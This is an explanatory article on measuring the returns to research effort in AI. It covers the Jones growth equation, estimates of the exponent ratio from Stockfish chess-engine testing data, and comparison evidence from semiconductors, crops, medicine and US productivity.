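# Measuring the Returns to Research Effort in AI

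## What the returns to research effort are

In growth economics, the returns to research effort measure how much a technology improves when people put more research into it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the technology is a model, a program that acquires its abilities through training, a long computation over large amounts of data. Models get better partly because companies buy more computing power to train them, and partly because researchers find ways to get more out of the same computing power. This research takes work from people, trial runs on expensive chips and, increasingly, work from AI systems themselves. Measuring its returns means estimating how much capability a given amount of research adds, and whether each further gain takes more research than the last.

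People who ask about the returns to research effort can mean three things. The first is capability gained per calendar year, which is the easiest to see because it only requires comparing this year's models with last year's. The second is capability gained per unit of research effort, and the third is capability gained per dollar, which also depends on salaries and the price of chips.

A steady yearly gain can hide falling returns. Suppose a laboratory makes its software twice as efficient every year, with 100 researchers in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. A chart of yearly progress would show a constant rate of improvement, even though the third doubling took four times as many people as the first and the laboratory could keep its pace only by hiring. Computer chips are a well-known real example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020)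 found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The return per dollar can be higher or lower than the return per unit of effort. If research spending doubles while the average price of researchers and chips falls by a third, the laboratory has three times the effort it had before. If software efficiency also triples, it has grown as fast as effort and faster than spending. When laboratories compete for researchers, effort can grow more slowly than spending, because part of the extra money goes into higher pay for the same people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the growth of effort as the growth of spending minus the growth of input prices. It also notes that no ready-made price index fits AI research, where computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

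### Efficiency, effective compute and effort

Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so A doubles when the computation needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training computation needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700. By this measure, A rose 700-fold, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

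Effective compute is training computation multiplied by A. If a company trains a new model with three times the computation of its old one and algorithms that are twice as efficient, it has six times the effective compute. This assumes that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a huge one. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption for convenience but warn that much of the progress so far has helped the largest runs most.

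Neither quantity directly measures capability. A threefold rise in A improves a model about as much as a threefold rise in training computation would, but how much more the model can then do is a separate question.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, one per cent more staff yields half a per cent more output. If the elasticity is the same at every scale, doubling output requires four times the staff.

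Research effort is the combined input of researchers' work, computing power for experiments and work by AI systems. These inputs have no common unit, so Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending. If a laboratory spends 60 per cent of its research budget on staff and 40 per cent on experiments, and staff grows at 10 per cent a year and experimental compute at 60 per cent, its effort grows at 30 per cent a year. This weighting assumes that a company keeping its costs down will move money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same progress, at which point an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If the company has misjudged, the shares are still somewhat informative, because they reflect what its managers believed each input was worth.

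Deciding whose work counts can also be hard. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of chess programs, where one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster because it starts from almost nobody, which makes the same technical progress look like a worse return. The paper also quotes Bloom and colleagues, who gave up on a similar case, the falling price of light. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and the economists did not know how to build one series for all the relevant research.

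### The Jones law of motion

The standard way to connect effort with progress is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. He wrote it for the productivity of a whole economy, and later researchers have applied it to chips, crops, medicine and software:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of A, the improvement per year as a fraction of its current level. On the right, I is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace and makes the units match. The exponents λ and β determine the returns to research effort.

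λ describes the returns to effort that people apply at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the speed by only about 41 per cent, because some of the researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. Another reason for λ to fall below 1 is that a field hires its most able people first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 essay on rapid technological change, cites evidence that λ is above 0.5 and suggests that it could be nearer 1 for AI researchers, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees no reason for the next copy of an AI system to be less able than the one before. That removes one source of the loss. Copies can still duplicate each other's work.

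β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then once A has doubled, the same effort produces half the growth rate it used to. The usual explanation is that people find the easy ideas first. "Harder" here has a proportional sense. With β at exactly 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount to A every year, and its percentage gain shrinks because the base has grown. With β between 0 and 1 the absolute additions get larger and the percentage gain still shrinks. At β = 0 and λ = 1 the equation turns into an older growth model, Paul Romer's of 1990, in which a fixed number of researchers produces a fixed percentage gain for ever. And β could in principle be negative, if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed team went faster and faster, though Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of software and AI have not found this from accumulated knowledge alone.

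The equation treats β as a constant, but it may not be one. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) describes a history in which each breakthrough, from AlexNet (a 2012 image-recognition network) to large language models, made room for new ideas, which researchers then exhausted faster than the previous set. If this is right, a β fitted across several breakthroughs is an average over quite different periods and may describe the current one badly.

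The ratio of the exponents gives the number that the whole subject turns on. Suppose that effort and efficiency each grow at a constant exponential rate, $g_I$ and $g_A$. Economists call this balanced growth. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But $A^{-\beta}$ is shrinking at the rate $\beta g_A$ while $I^{\lambda}$ is growing at the rate $\lambda g_I$, and the product stays constant only if the two rates are equal:

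$$\lambda g_I = \beta g_A \quad\text{so}\quad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

The returns to research effort, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows at 20 per cent a year while effort grows at 40 per cent, r is 0.5. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) explains r in terms of doublings. If efficiency doubles when the number of researchers doubles, r is 1, and if efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

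That wording leaves out the timing. A laboratory that doubles its staff overnight does not have twice the technology in the morning. Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, prefers for this reason to count cumulative inputs: in Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, 200 people working for a year are twice the input of 100 people working for a year. Solving the Jones equation shows when that bookkeeping is right:

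$$A(t)^{\beta} = A(0)^{\beta} + \beta\theta\int_0^t I(s)^{\lambda}\,ds$$

Progress depends on the sum, over time, of effort raised to the power λ. When λ = 1, that sum is all the research effort to date, so 200 people working for one year achieve as much as 100 people working for two. When λ = 0.5, the 200 people achieve only about 71 per cent as much as the 100 do, because of crowding. In either case, doubling effort at every date in a field's history multiplies A by $2^r$, once the starting level has become negligible. This is probably the clearest interpretation of r.

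Erdil and colleagues add that the measure used for A should grow exponentially, at least eventually, when effort does. A test score that rises by ten points a year does not meet this condition, so one would have to use its exponential instead. Any value of r is therefore specific to the measures of output and effort used, and comparing two values requires checking both measures.

### Growing effort and frozen effort

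For example, suppose λ and β are both 1, so that r is 1, and A and I both start at 1. Suppose also that efficiency initially grows at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1, per year. If that rate stayed constant, efficiency would triple every year. With these values, the Jones equation reduces to $dA/dt = 1.1 \times I$.

If effort triples every year, efficiency can keep tripling, reaching 243 times its starting level after five years. If effort stays at 1, the solution is $A = 1 + 1.1t$, which gives about 2.1 after one year and 6.5 after five. The last column of the table keeps r at 1 but sets both exponents to 0.5.

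| Years | Effort triples yearly | Effort frozen, λ = β = 1 | Effort frozen, λ = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 81 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 243 | 6.5 | 14.0 |

In the growing programme, efficiency triples every year, but with both exponents at 1 the fifth tripling takes 81 times as much research as the first. An r of 1 therefore still involves diminishing returns in this sense, because the research needed for the same proportional gain grows exactly as fast as effort does.

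In the frozen programme, the researchers remain as productive as ever in absolute terms, adding 1.1 to A each year. That is a gain of 110 per cent in the first year, but only about 20 per cent by the fifth. After five years, efficiency is at the level that the growing programme reaches in one year and eight months.

The last column shows that r alone does not determine how efficiency grows once effort is frozen. With both exponents at 0.5, the growing programme follows the same path as before, reaching 243 times its starting efficiency after five years, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the record of steady growth. If effort is frozen, however, efficiency reaches 6.5 times its starting level in the earlier case and 14 times in this one. The ratio r determines how fast efficiency grows in the long run if effort keeps growing, but how sharply progress slows when effort stops growing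 depends on β, which cannot be recovered from a ratio of two growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues derive the general rule in a slightly different notation: the growth rate of A changes at the proportional rate $\lambda g_I - \beta g_A$. This rate is zero under balanced growth. Under a freeze only the second term remains, so progress slows more gradually when β is smaller.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues also use tripling as the rate for both efficiency and effort in a rough calculation about AI. But the exponents here are only meant to keep the arithmetic simple, and no AI company has frozen its research to see what happens.

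### What people want the number for

The simplest use of r is forecasting. Multiplying the growth rate of research effort that laboratories plan by r gives the long-run growth rate of efficiency. If effort doubles every year, efficiency also doubles every year when r is 1, and grows by about 41 per cent a year when r is 0.5.

The same reasoning applies when inputs grow more slowly. Money, electricity, chips or qualified people may run short, or governments and companies may decide to hold research back. Suppose effort has tripled every year for several years, then starts only doubling every year. If r is 1, efficiency will eventually also only double each year. This slowdown is gradual, so for a while efficiency will improve faster than the slower growth in effort can sustain.

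The most debated use of these estimates concerns AI systems that do AI research. If better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, progress itself adds to research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out the conventional inference from history that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research that went into them, so that r is above 1, this loop would speed up by itself once AI does all of the research. If r is below 1, the loop would slow down. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research, and the two loops together have to overcome the diminishing returns.

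The algebra makes the threshold of 1 look more reliable than it may be. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives two reasons for caution. First, the simple loop assumes that thinking is the only input. If research also needs experiments that better software does not make much cheaper, the loop is weaker than r suggests. Second, the loop needs gains in the efficiency of running AI systems, because these gains multiply the number of AI researchers, but some of the available records cover the efficiency of training AI systems instead. r could be above 1 for training and below 1 for running, or the reverse.

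## Estimating returns from a time series, worked on a chess engine

To estimate r from history, a researcher needs time series for both efficiency and research effort, with enough points in each to see whether progress changes speed when effort does. Few fields keep such records, and for most kinds of software the only known figure is an average rate of improvement over several years. Stockfish, a free chess engine (a program that chooses chess moves), is an exception because its volunteers develop and test it in public. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate more weight than the estimates for other software.

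Erdil and colleagues describe four ways to estimate r from such records: dividing one growth rate by the other, linear regression, maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating. Dividing the growth rates needs the least data and maximum likelihood needs the most. For Stockfish, the estimates from these two methods differ by a factor of three.

### Measuring progress and effort in chess

Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent against them. Stockfish's developers rate new versions by playing long matches. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020) mentions matches of 40,000 games, with one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move.

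A rating is not an efficiency. But an engine also plays better when it has longer to think, so one can express an improvement as the extra thinking time that would have raised the old program's rating by the same amount. Erdil and colleagues convert a gain of ΔE Elo points into a computation saving with an exponential rule:

$$\text{factor} = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta E}{142.987}\right)$$

By this rule, 99 points count as a doubling of A. The constant agrees with a measurement in *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, where a program that runs 1 per cent faster gains 1.43 points in one-minute games.

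Erdil and colleagues measure effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network of volunteers' computers that tests proposed changes to Stockfish. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change normally has to pass a test in fast games and then another in slow ones. Each test runs until the results are clear enough to accept or reject the change. For version 15, released in 2022, Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about one in 65.

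Daily test counts are public, which is rare for a measure of research effort. They exclude the hours a developer spends on an idea before submitting it. They also weight every test equally, although small improvements take more games to detect than large ones and the computing power behind the tests has changed. By version 16, Stockfish could run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores.

### Dividing the growth rates

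Under balanced growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so the quickest estimate needs only the start and end of each series. Stockfish's efficiency grew at 55 per cent a year and the number of tests at 23 per cent:

$$r \approx \frac{g_A}{g_I} = \frac{0.55}{0.23} \approx 2.4$$

If this were right, twice as many tests throughout the project's history would have made the engine about five times as efficient as it is. Returns to research effort in chess programming would be far above the threshold of 1.

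The division is exact only if both series grow exponentially. Erdil and colleagues prove that it is also close when effort rises steadily and λ is large. With a small λ, it can be far off. In the earlier example of the laboratory that freezes its effort, with λ and β both at 1, efficiency rises 6.5-fold in five years while effort does not grow, so the division gives an infinite r, although the true value is 1.

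A researcher who already knows λ can do better by solving the Jones equation for the β that fits three measurements of A and the full history of effort. But people usually want to estimate λ too.

### Linear regression

Taking logarithms of both sides of the Jones equation turns it into a sum, which a standard regression can fit:

$$\log g \approx \log\theta + \lambda\log\bar{I} - \beta\log A + \varepsilon$$

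Here g is the growth rate of efficiency over a short interval, $\bar{I}$ is the average effort in that interval, A is the efficiency at the start of the interval and ε is an error term. The regression finds the β and λ that minimize the sum of squared errors. In effect, it estimates λ by comparing intervals with similar efficiency but different numbers of tests, and β by comparing intervals with similar numbers of tests but different efficiency.

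The method has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), so it needs at least three intervals, which means four measurements of A. Estimating the size of the errors takes a fifth measurement. In practice the method needs many more measurements, and they have to be close together, because the average $\bar{I}$ is a poor substitute for effort that changes a lot within an interval.

Frequent measurements cause a different problem. If A does not change between two measurements, its growth rate is zero and the logarithm of that rate is minus infinity. If A falls, the growth rate is negative and has no real logarithm. This can happen even in a field that is making progress. In the one-minute games of the Computer Chess Index (2026), a table of engine ratings, Stockfish 15.1 has a rating of 3596 and its predecessor 15.0 has 3605. The difference may be only measurement error, but the regression cannot use that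 interval. Combining it with its neighbours would give a positive growth rate, but the longer interval would make the approximation worse.

### Collinearity

Regression also needs efficiency and effort to move somewhat independently. If both grow at constant exponential rates, every pair of exponents with the right ratio fits the history equally well, as in the earlier example of the growing programme. The data then determine r but not λ or β individually. Statisticians call this problem collinearity.

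Real series are never perfectly correlated, but a high correlation does much of the same damage. If the correlation between log A and log I is ρ, a researcher who wants to estimate β and λ separately needs more data by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

than if the two series were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 observations are worth about 19. Erdil and colleagues find a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and the number of researchers in the United States, which reduces 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three. The formula comes from regression, but every estimator has the same difficulty, because no method can separate two causes that always change together.

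In the Stockfish data, efficiency and the number of tests are much less correlated, so it is possible to estimate both exponents.

### Maximum likelihood

In the Jones equation, the same effort applied to the same technology always produces the same progress. In practice, some months of testing turn up a good idea and others do not. Erdil and colleagues add this randomness to the equation and then look for the exponents that make the observed history most probable.

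One can think of research effort as setting the speed of a clock. A day with 200 tests moves the clock further than a day with 100, though only twice as far if λ is 1. The total movement between two dates is

$$\tau = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} I(t)^{\lambda}\,dt$$

and over a short interval, progress consists of a steady part and a random part:

$$\frac{A(t_2)^{\beta}-A(t_1)^{\beta}}{\beta} \approx \mu\tau + c\,A(t_1)^{\beta-\beta/\alpha}\,\tau^{1/\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

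Without the last term, this is the ordinary solution of the Jones equation, with μ in place of θ. In the last term, c sets the size of the random part and ε is a random draw from a stable distribution. The parameter α determines how often extreme draws occur. At α = 2 the draws follow a normal distribution, and below 2 there are occasional large jumps. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues use a version in which these jumps go upwards.

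For any choice of parameters, the formula gives a probability density for moving from one measured value of A to the next. Multiplying these densities over the record gives the likelihood, and a computer searches for the parameters that maximize it. The Stockfish record has 255 measurements of A and a test count for every day. To see how much the estimates depend on chance, Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data and used the spread of the results as the standard error.

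| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

With these exponents, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31 per cent, and each doubling of efficiency reduces the growth rate that a fixed number of tests can sustain by about 28 per cent. The estimate of r is a little more than one standard error below 1, so the true value could still be above that threshold. Epoch AI calls the estimate weak evidence against a runaway loop, provided that AI research resembles work on chess engines.

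Maximum likelihood makes the fullest use of a long record, but only if the random part of the model has the right form. Erdil and colleagues consider several forms that agree on the steady part. In one, all tests running at the same time share the same luck, and in another each unit of effort has its own. They report that the choice of form substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r. They consider regression safer when they have serious doubts about the form of the model.

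### Why the two answers differ

The division assumes balanced growth, which Stockfish had not reached. With an r of 0.825, tests that grow at 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent, but efficiency grew at 55 per cent. According to the fitted equation, this was the fast early growth of a young project, and it was already slowing.

The table below shows how much this matters by applying the Jones equation, with the fitted exponents and no randomness, to an imaginary engine. The engine's tests grow at 23 per cent a year, and I set its starting growth rate so that its efficiency grows at an average of 55 per cent a year over ten years. All rates compound continuously.

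| Period used for the division | Growth of efficiency per year | Growth of tests per year | Resulting estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 126% | 23% | 5.5 |
| Fifth year | 46% | 23% | 2.0 |
| Tenth year | 30% | 23% | 1.3 |
| All ten years | 55% | 23% | 2.4 |
| Distant future | 19% | 23% | 0.82 |

The true r is 0.82 throughout, but the division gives estimates of 5.5 or lower, depending on which years are used. The ten-year average reproduces the 2.4 that Erdil and colleagues get for the real engine. Near the long-run path, the remaining error shrinks at a rate of λ times the growth rate of effort, here about 9 per cent a year, so it takes almost eight years to halve. The division is more accurate when λ is large because the error shrinks faster.

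### The jump of 2020

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced the engine's standard way of scoring a position with a small neural network, a technique known as NNUE. Version 12, the first release with the network, gained 105 points over version 11 in the one-minute games of the Computer Chess Index. Version 11 was less than eight months older. The engine had gained 104 points in the three years before version 11. By the exponential rule, the jump to version 12 made the engine about 2.1 times as efficient.

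The jump raises the estimate from division, but not by enough to explain the threefold gap. Removing a factor of 2.1 from roughly a decade of growth would lower the ratio from 2.4 to about 2.

The 2020 jump has more influence on the maximum likelihood fit. If the random part followed a bell curve, a jump of this size would be almost impossible, and the search would distort the other parameters to make it less improbable. Erdil and colleagues therefore chose a family of distributions that allows for jumps. Even so, jumps this large were uncommon in the histories they simulated from the fitted model.

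Measuring effort by the number of Fishtest tests misses some of the research behind the network. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Yu Nasu introduced the technique in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Hisayori Noda built the version of Stockfish that used it. Nasu's work on shogi contributed to the engine's largest single gain, but the test count does not include it.

### What an Elo point is worth

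The estimate of r also depends on the constant in the exponential rule. Halving the constant would double the logarithm of every efficiency gain, so the same tests would have produced twice the proportional progress. β would then halve, λ would stay the same and r would double. The constant used here is 143, and r would exceed 1 only if it were below about 118. Stockfish's developers found that a 1 per cent speed-up was worth 2.10 points in fast games, which implies a constant of about 210 and would reduce r to 0.56.

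The constant also changes as the engine improves. In very fast games from one set of opening positions, 20 per cent more thinking time added 38 rating points to version 7 but fewer than 25 to version 15. Gaining a point therefore takes more computation in a recent version than in an old one, so a single constant understates recent progress relative to early progress.

A direct comparison suggests that the error is large. In one-minute games from a similar set of openings, version 17 was 164 points stronger than version 14, which is a factor of 3.1 under the exponential rule. But when the developers gave version 14 eight times as much time, it was still 46 points behind. The developers estimated the true factor at about 16 in these games and about 6 in fast ones. The lower figure matches the claim in Stockfish's announcement of version 17 that upgrading from version 14 would let users analyse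 games at least six times faster.

The extra thinking time in that match implies a constant of about 57. Using 57 instead of 143 greatly changes the estimate of recent progress. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 gained up to 46 points on version 17. A 46-point gain represents a 38 per cent increase in efficiency if the constant is 143, but more than a doubling if it is 57.

Erdil and colleagues collected their data in July 2023, before versions 17 and 18 existed, so these figures do not directly correct their estimate. But they suggest that some of the slowdown in the fitted equation comes from the conversion, and that the true r for chess is higher than 0.825, possibly above 1. The standard error of 0.15 does not include this uncertainty, because all 100 repetitions of the fit used the same constant.

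### Testing whether the input matters

All of this assumes that more tests lead to faster progress. Stockfish might have improved at the same pace with half as many, in which case λ in the Jones equation would be zero. Erdil and colleagues argue that an input measure should at least pass a test against this possibility before anyone relies on it for predictions.

They fitted the model twice, once with λ free and once with λ fixed at zero, and compared the likelihoods. The free version always fits at least as well because it has an extra parameter, so they tested whether the improvement was larger than chance would explain. For Stockfish the p-value was 0.004, meaning that if tests had no effect, an improvement at least this large would occur about four times in 1,000. The same test on US productivity data found no significant improvement.

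They then cross-validated the result by fitting both versions to the first 80 per cent of the measurements and comparing how well each predicted the remaining 20 per cent. The log-likelihood of the later data was 2.79 nats (natural-log units) higher under the version with λ free, which means that version made the data about 16 times as probable as did the version in which tests have no effect.

The split is at 80 per cent so that the first part includes the 2020 jump. If the jump had been in the second part, fitting both versions to the smooth history before it would have made large jumps seem very unlikely. The better result would then have gone to whichever version happened to allow for slightly more extreme draws, which has nothing to do with the effect of testing.

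Erdil and colleagues consider the evidence weaker than they would like and think that more controls or a different specification could overturn it. The evidence also concerns only whether λ is above zero, so a small p-value here is no evidence about whether r is above or below 1.

### Reverse causation

Volunteers decide when to propose changes and lend their computers. If they do so mainly when the engine is improving quickly, faster progress also leads to more tests, and the fit will overstate how much testing improves the engine. If they work hardest when progress has stalled, the fit will understate it. More data of the same kind would not help, because the same correlation can arise whether tests cause progress or progress causes tests.

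Economists usually deal with this by using an instrument, a variable that affects progress only through its effect on research effort. Suppose a company lends Fishtest a thousand processors for a winter because it has cancelled another project. The loan increases the number of tests for a reason unrelated to the state of chess programming. If tests rise by 20 per cent and the growth rate of efficiency rises by 8 per cent, λ is about 0.4. A loan from a company that had read about the new neural network would not work as an instrument, because the network also improved the engine directly.

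Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrumental variable and did not find one. They needed one with plenty of data, and the assumption that it was independent of the engine's prospects had to be clearly more believable than the same assumption about the number of tests. Even a good instrument usually makes estimates noisier, so the effect of testing might no longer be distinguishable from zero.

### Bayesian updating

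When a field has only one or two measurements of progress, many combinations of λ and β fit them equally well, and maximum likelihood cannot choose between them. Bayesian updating starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what one believes about the parameters before seeing the data. It then weights each combination by how well it predicts the data:

$$P(\beta,\lambda \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \beta,\lambda)\,P(\beta,\lambda)$$

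The first factor on the right is the likelihood, from the same kind of random model as before, and the second is the prior. The full calculation also includes θ and the size of the random part. With a record as long as Stockfish's, the data would outweigh any reasonable prior, so the result would be close to the maximum likelihood estimate.

Erdil and colleagues use the method for fields such as computer vision and logic solvers, where they have a single average growth rate for efficiency. They start with very broad priors for λ and β, each with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from about 0.08 to 12.7. These imply a range for r of 0.027 to 37.5. One growth rate narrows that range considerably, because many combinations of λ and β would have produced much faster or slower progress than the field made.

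With so little data, however, the result depends heavily on the prior. Erdil and colleagues had to assume a typical starting pace to interpret a growth rate, and they chose one at which efficiency and effort grow exponentially together. If a field progressed much more slowly than that, the calculation tends to count part of the shortfall as diminishing returns and give a lower r. Someone who has already seen the data may also choose a prior that reflects them, which would use the same evidence twice.

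Erdil and colleagues still prefer this method to dividing growth rates, because it at least produces a range. But the range depends on the Jones equation and the measure of effort being right. Neither can be tested against a single growth rate, because some combination of λ and β will always fit it.

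## Evidence from other fields: semiconductors, crops, medicine and the whole economy

Stockfish is one program with about a decade of usable history. Some older fields have much longer records of both research and results, and Bloom and colleagues assembled such records for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the whole US economy. They wanted to test the assumption, made in many models of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving by a constant percentage every year.

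Their measure is research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers who work on it. If λ in the Jones equation is 1, this is

$$\frac{g_A}{I} = \theta A^{-\beta}$$

If the assumption is right, β is zero and research productivity never changes. But Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling in almost every series they examined.

### Turning spending into researchers

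Companies and governments usually record their research spending rather than the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided research spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of such graduates the money could have hired, or the "effective number of researchers". Suppose a research budget rises from $10 million to $60 million while a graduate's income rises from $10,000 to $30,000. Spending grows sixfold, but the effective number of researchers only doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000.

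The budget also pays for equipment and materials, so dividing it by wages counts that spending as researchers too. Bloom and colleagues justify the division with a growth model in which wages rise in step with technology. Spending must then rise just to keep the same team, so anyone who used raw spending would see research productivity fall even if a constant team could sustain constant growth.

They set λ to 1, partly because economists disagree on its value. They also expect crowding to matter less when research expands over decades than when it doubles in a year. As a check, they repeated the calculations with λ at 0.75.

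### Chips

From 1971, the number of transistors on a processor doubled about every two years, or grew by 35 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues took this rate as constant and added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 semiconductor equipment makers. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate did not rise, research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 per cent a year.

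The factor of 18 depends on whose research counts. Many of these companies also worked on other things, and weighting each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors reduces the factor to 8. (Intel's semiconductor share of patents fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010.) Counting all the research at specialist chip companies but giving less weight to conglomerates and makers of memory chips raises the factor to 26. Counting only Intel raises it to 347, because Intel was young in 1971 and did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research.

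Dividing 35 per cent by these rates of decline gives an r of about 5 for the main series, 7 for the patent-weighted one and 2.6 for Intel alone. All three are well above 1, but choosing the wrong list of companies could change the estimate by a factor of almost three.

### Crops and medicine

For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, Bloom and colleagues measured output as the growth rate of yield per acre between 1969 and 2009. They preferred this to yield per farmer, which also depends on tractors and other machinery. They used two measures of research, a narrow one that covers work on better seeds and a broader one that adds crop protection, such as pesticides.

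Research on corn seeds rose 23-fold, and research productivity fell 52-fold. Productivity fell by a larger factor because the growth rate of corn yields also dropped by more than half. The exception is cotton, where research in the broader series rose only 1.7-fold and became slightly more productive.

Bloom and colleagues doubt that a move onto worse farmland hid the gains from better seeds. They argue that the acreage of some crops shrank, and that land quality would have had to deteriorate at an implausible and increasing rate to account for the results.

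For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress by the years of life that falling death rates saved, and research by the number of publications on each disease. The results depend heavily on which publications are counted. Publications about cancer rose 3.5-fold between 1975 and 2006, while the years saved per publication fell by a factor of 1.2. If only reports of clinical trials are counted, the number of publications rose 14-fold and the years saved per report fell by a factor of 4.8.

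Cancer research productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

### Companies and the whole economy

The case studies might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also used the accounts of publicly traded US companies since 1980, measuring output as growth in sales, employment or stock market value. Among the 469 companies they could follow across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average and sales growth per researcher fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at about 12 per cent of these companies.

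This sample excludes any decade in which a company shrank, since negative growth does not come from innovation. The exclusion makes research look more productive than it was, because it removes companies that spent heavily on research and still lost sales. When Bloom and colleagues included those decades and set growth in them at 1 per cent, research productivity still fell about eightfold. They also examined manufacturing companies in US census data, counting scientists instead of using deflated spending, and found that research productivity fell 6 per cent a year.

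Research productivity has also fallen for the US economy as a whole, so new technologies have not made up for the decline in old ones. Case studies alone could not show this, because research productivity can fall within each technology and remain constant for the economy if new technologies keep replacing old ones, as electric power replaced steam. Bloom and colleagues therefore used total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, US research effort rose 23-fold while TFP growth fell by a factor of a little under two, so research productivity fell 41-fold. At that pace, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

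### Returns field by field

These series give two estimates of r. One is the familiar division of output growth by effort growth, which assumes balanced growth. The other uses β. With λ at 1, research productivity falls at the rate $\beta g_A$, so

$$\beta = \frac{\text{annual fall in research productivity}}{g_A}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

This works even when growth is speeding up or slowing down, but only if λ is 1. The table uses the β values from the 2017 working paper. For crops and companies, output growth is the annual fall in research productivity divided by β, so it is approximate.

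| Field | Effort growth per year | Output growth per year | Output growth ÷ effort growth | r from β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 35% | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| US total factor productivity | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Corn, seeds only | 7.8% | 1.4% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, seeds only | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
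| Cotton, seeds only | 5.9% | 1.4% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.1 | none (β below 0) |
| Wheat, seeds only | 4.5% | 0.9% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Company sales, three decades | 6.7% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Company employment, three decades | 6.9% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.56 |

Medicine is missing because r requires an output that grows exponentially, and years of life saved do not.

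The estimates of r depend little on the value assumed for λ, because r is the ratio of λ to β and a lower λ reduces β almost in proportion. If λ is 0.75, US research productivity falls by 4.1 per cent a year and β is about 2.7, which gives an r of 0.27 instead of 0.29. For chips, r stays at about 5.

Chips have a high value even though their research productivity fell faster than that of the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues attribute this faster fall to the very rapid growth of research effort on chips. Each doubling of the transistor count made the next one only slightly harder, but the growing effort produced more than 20 doublings. They suspect that companies accepted the decline because so many industries wanted better chips.

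Progress in chips did not run away, even with an r of 5. The r = 1 threshold for runaway progress depends on a feedback loop in which the technology does the research on its successor, and denser chips did only part of that research.

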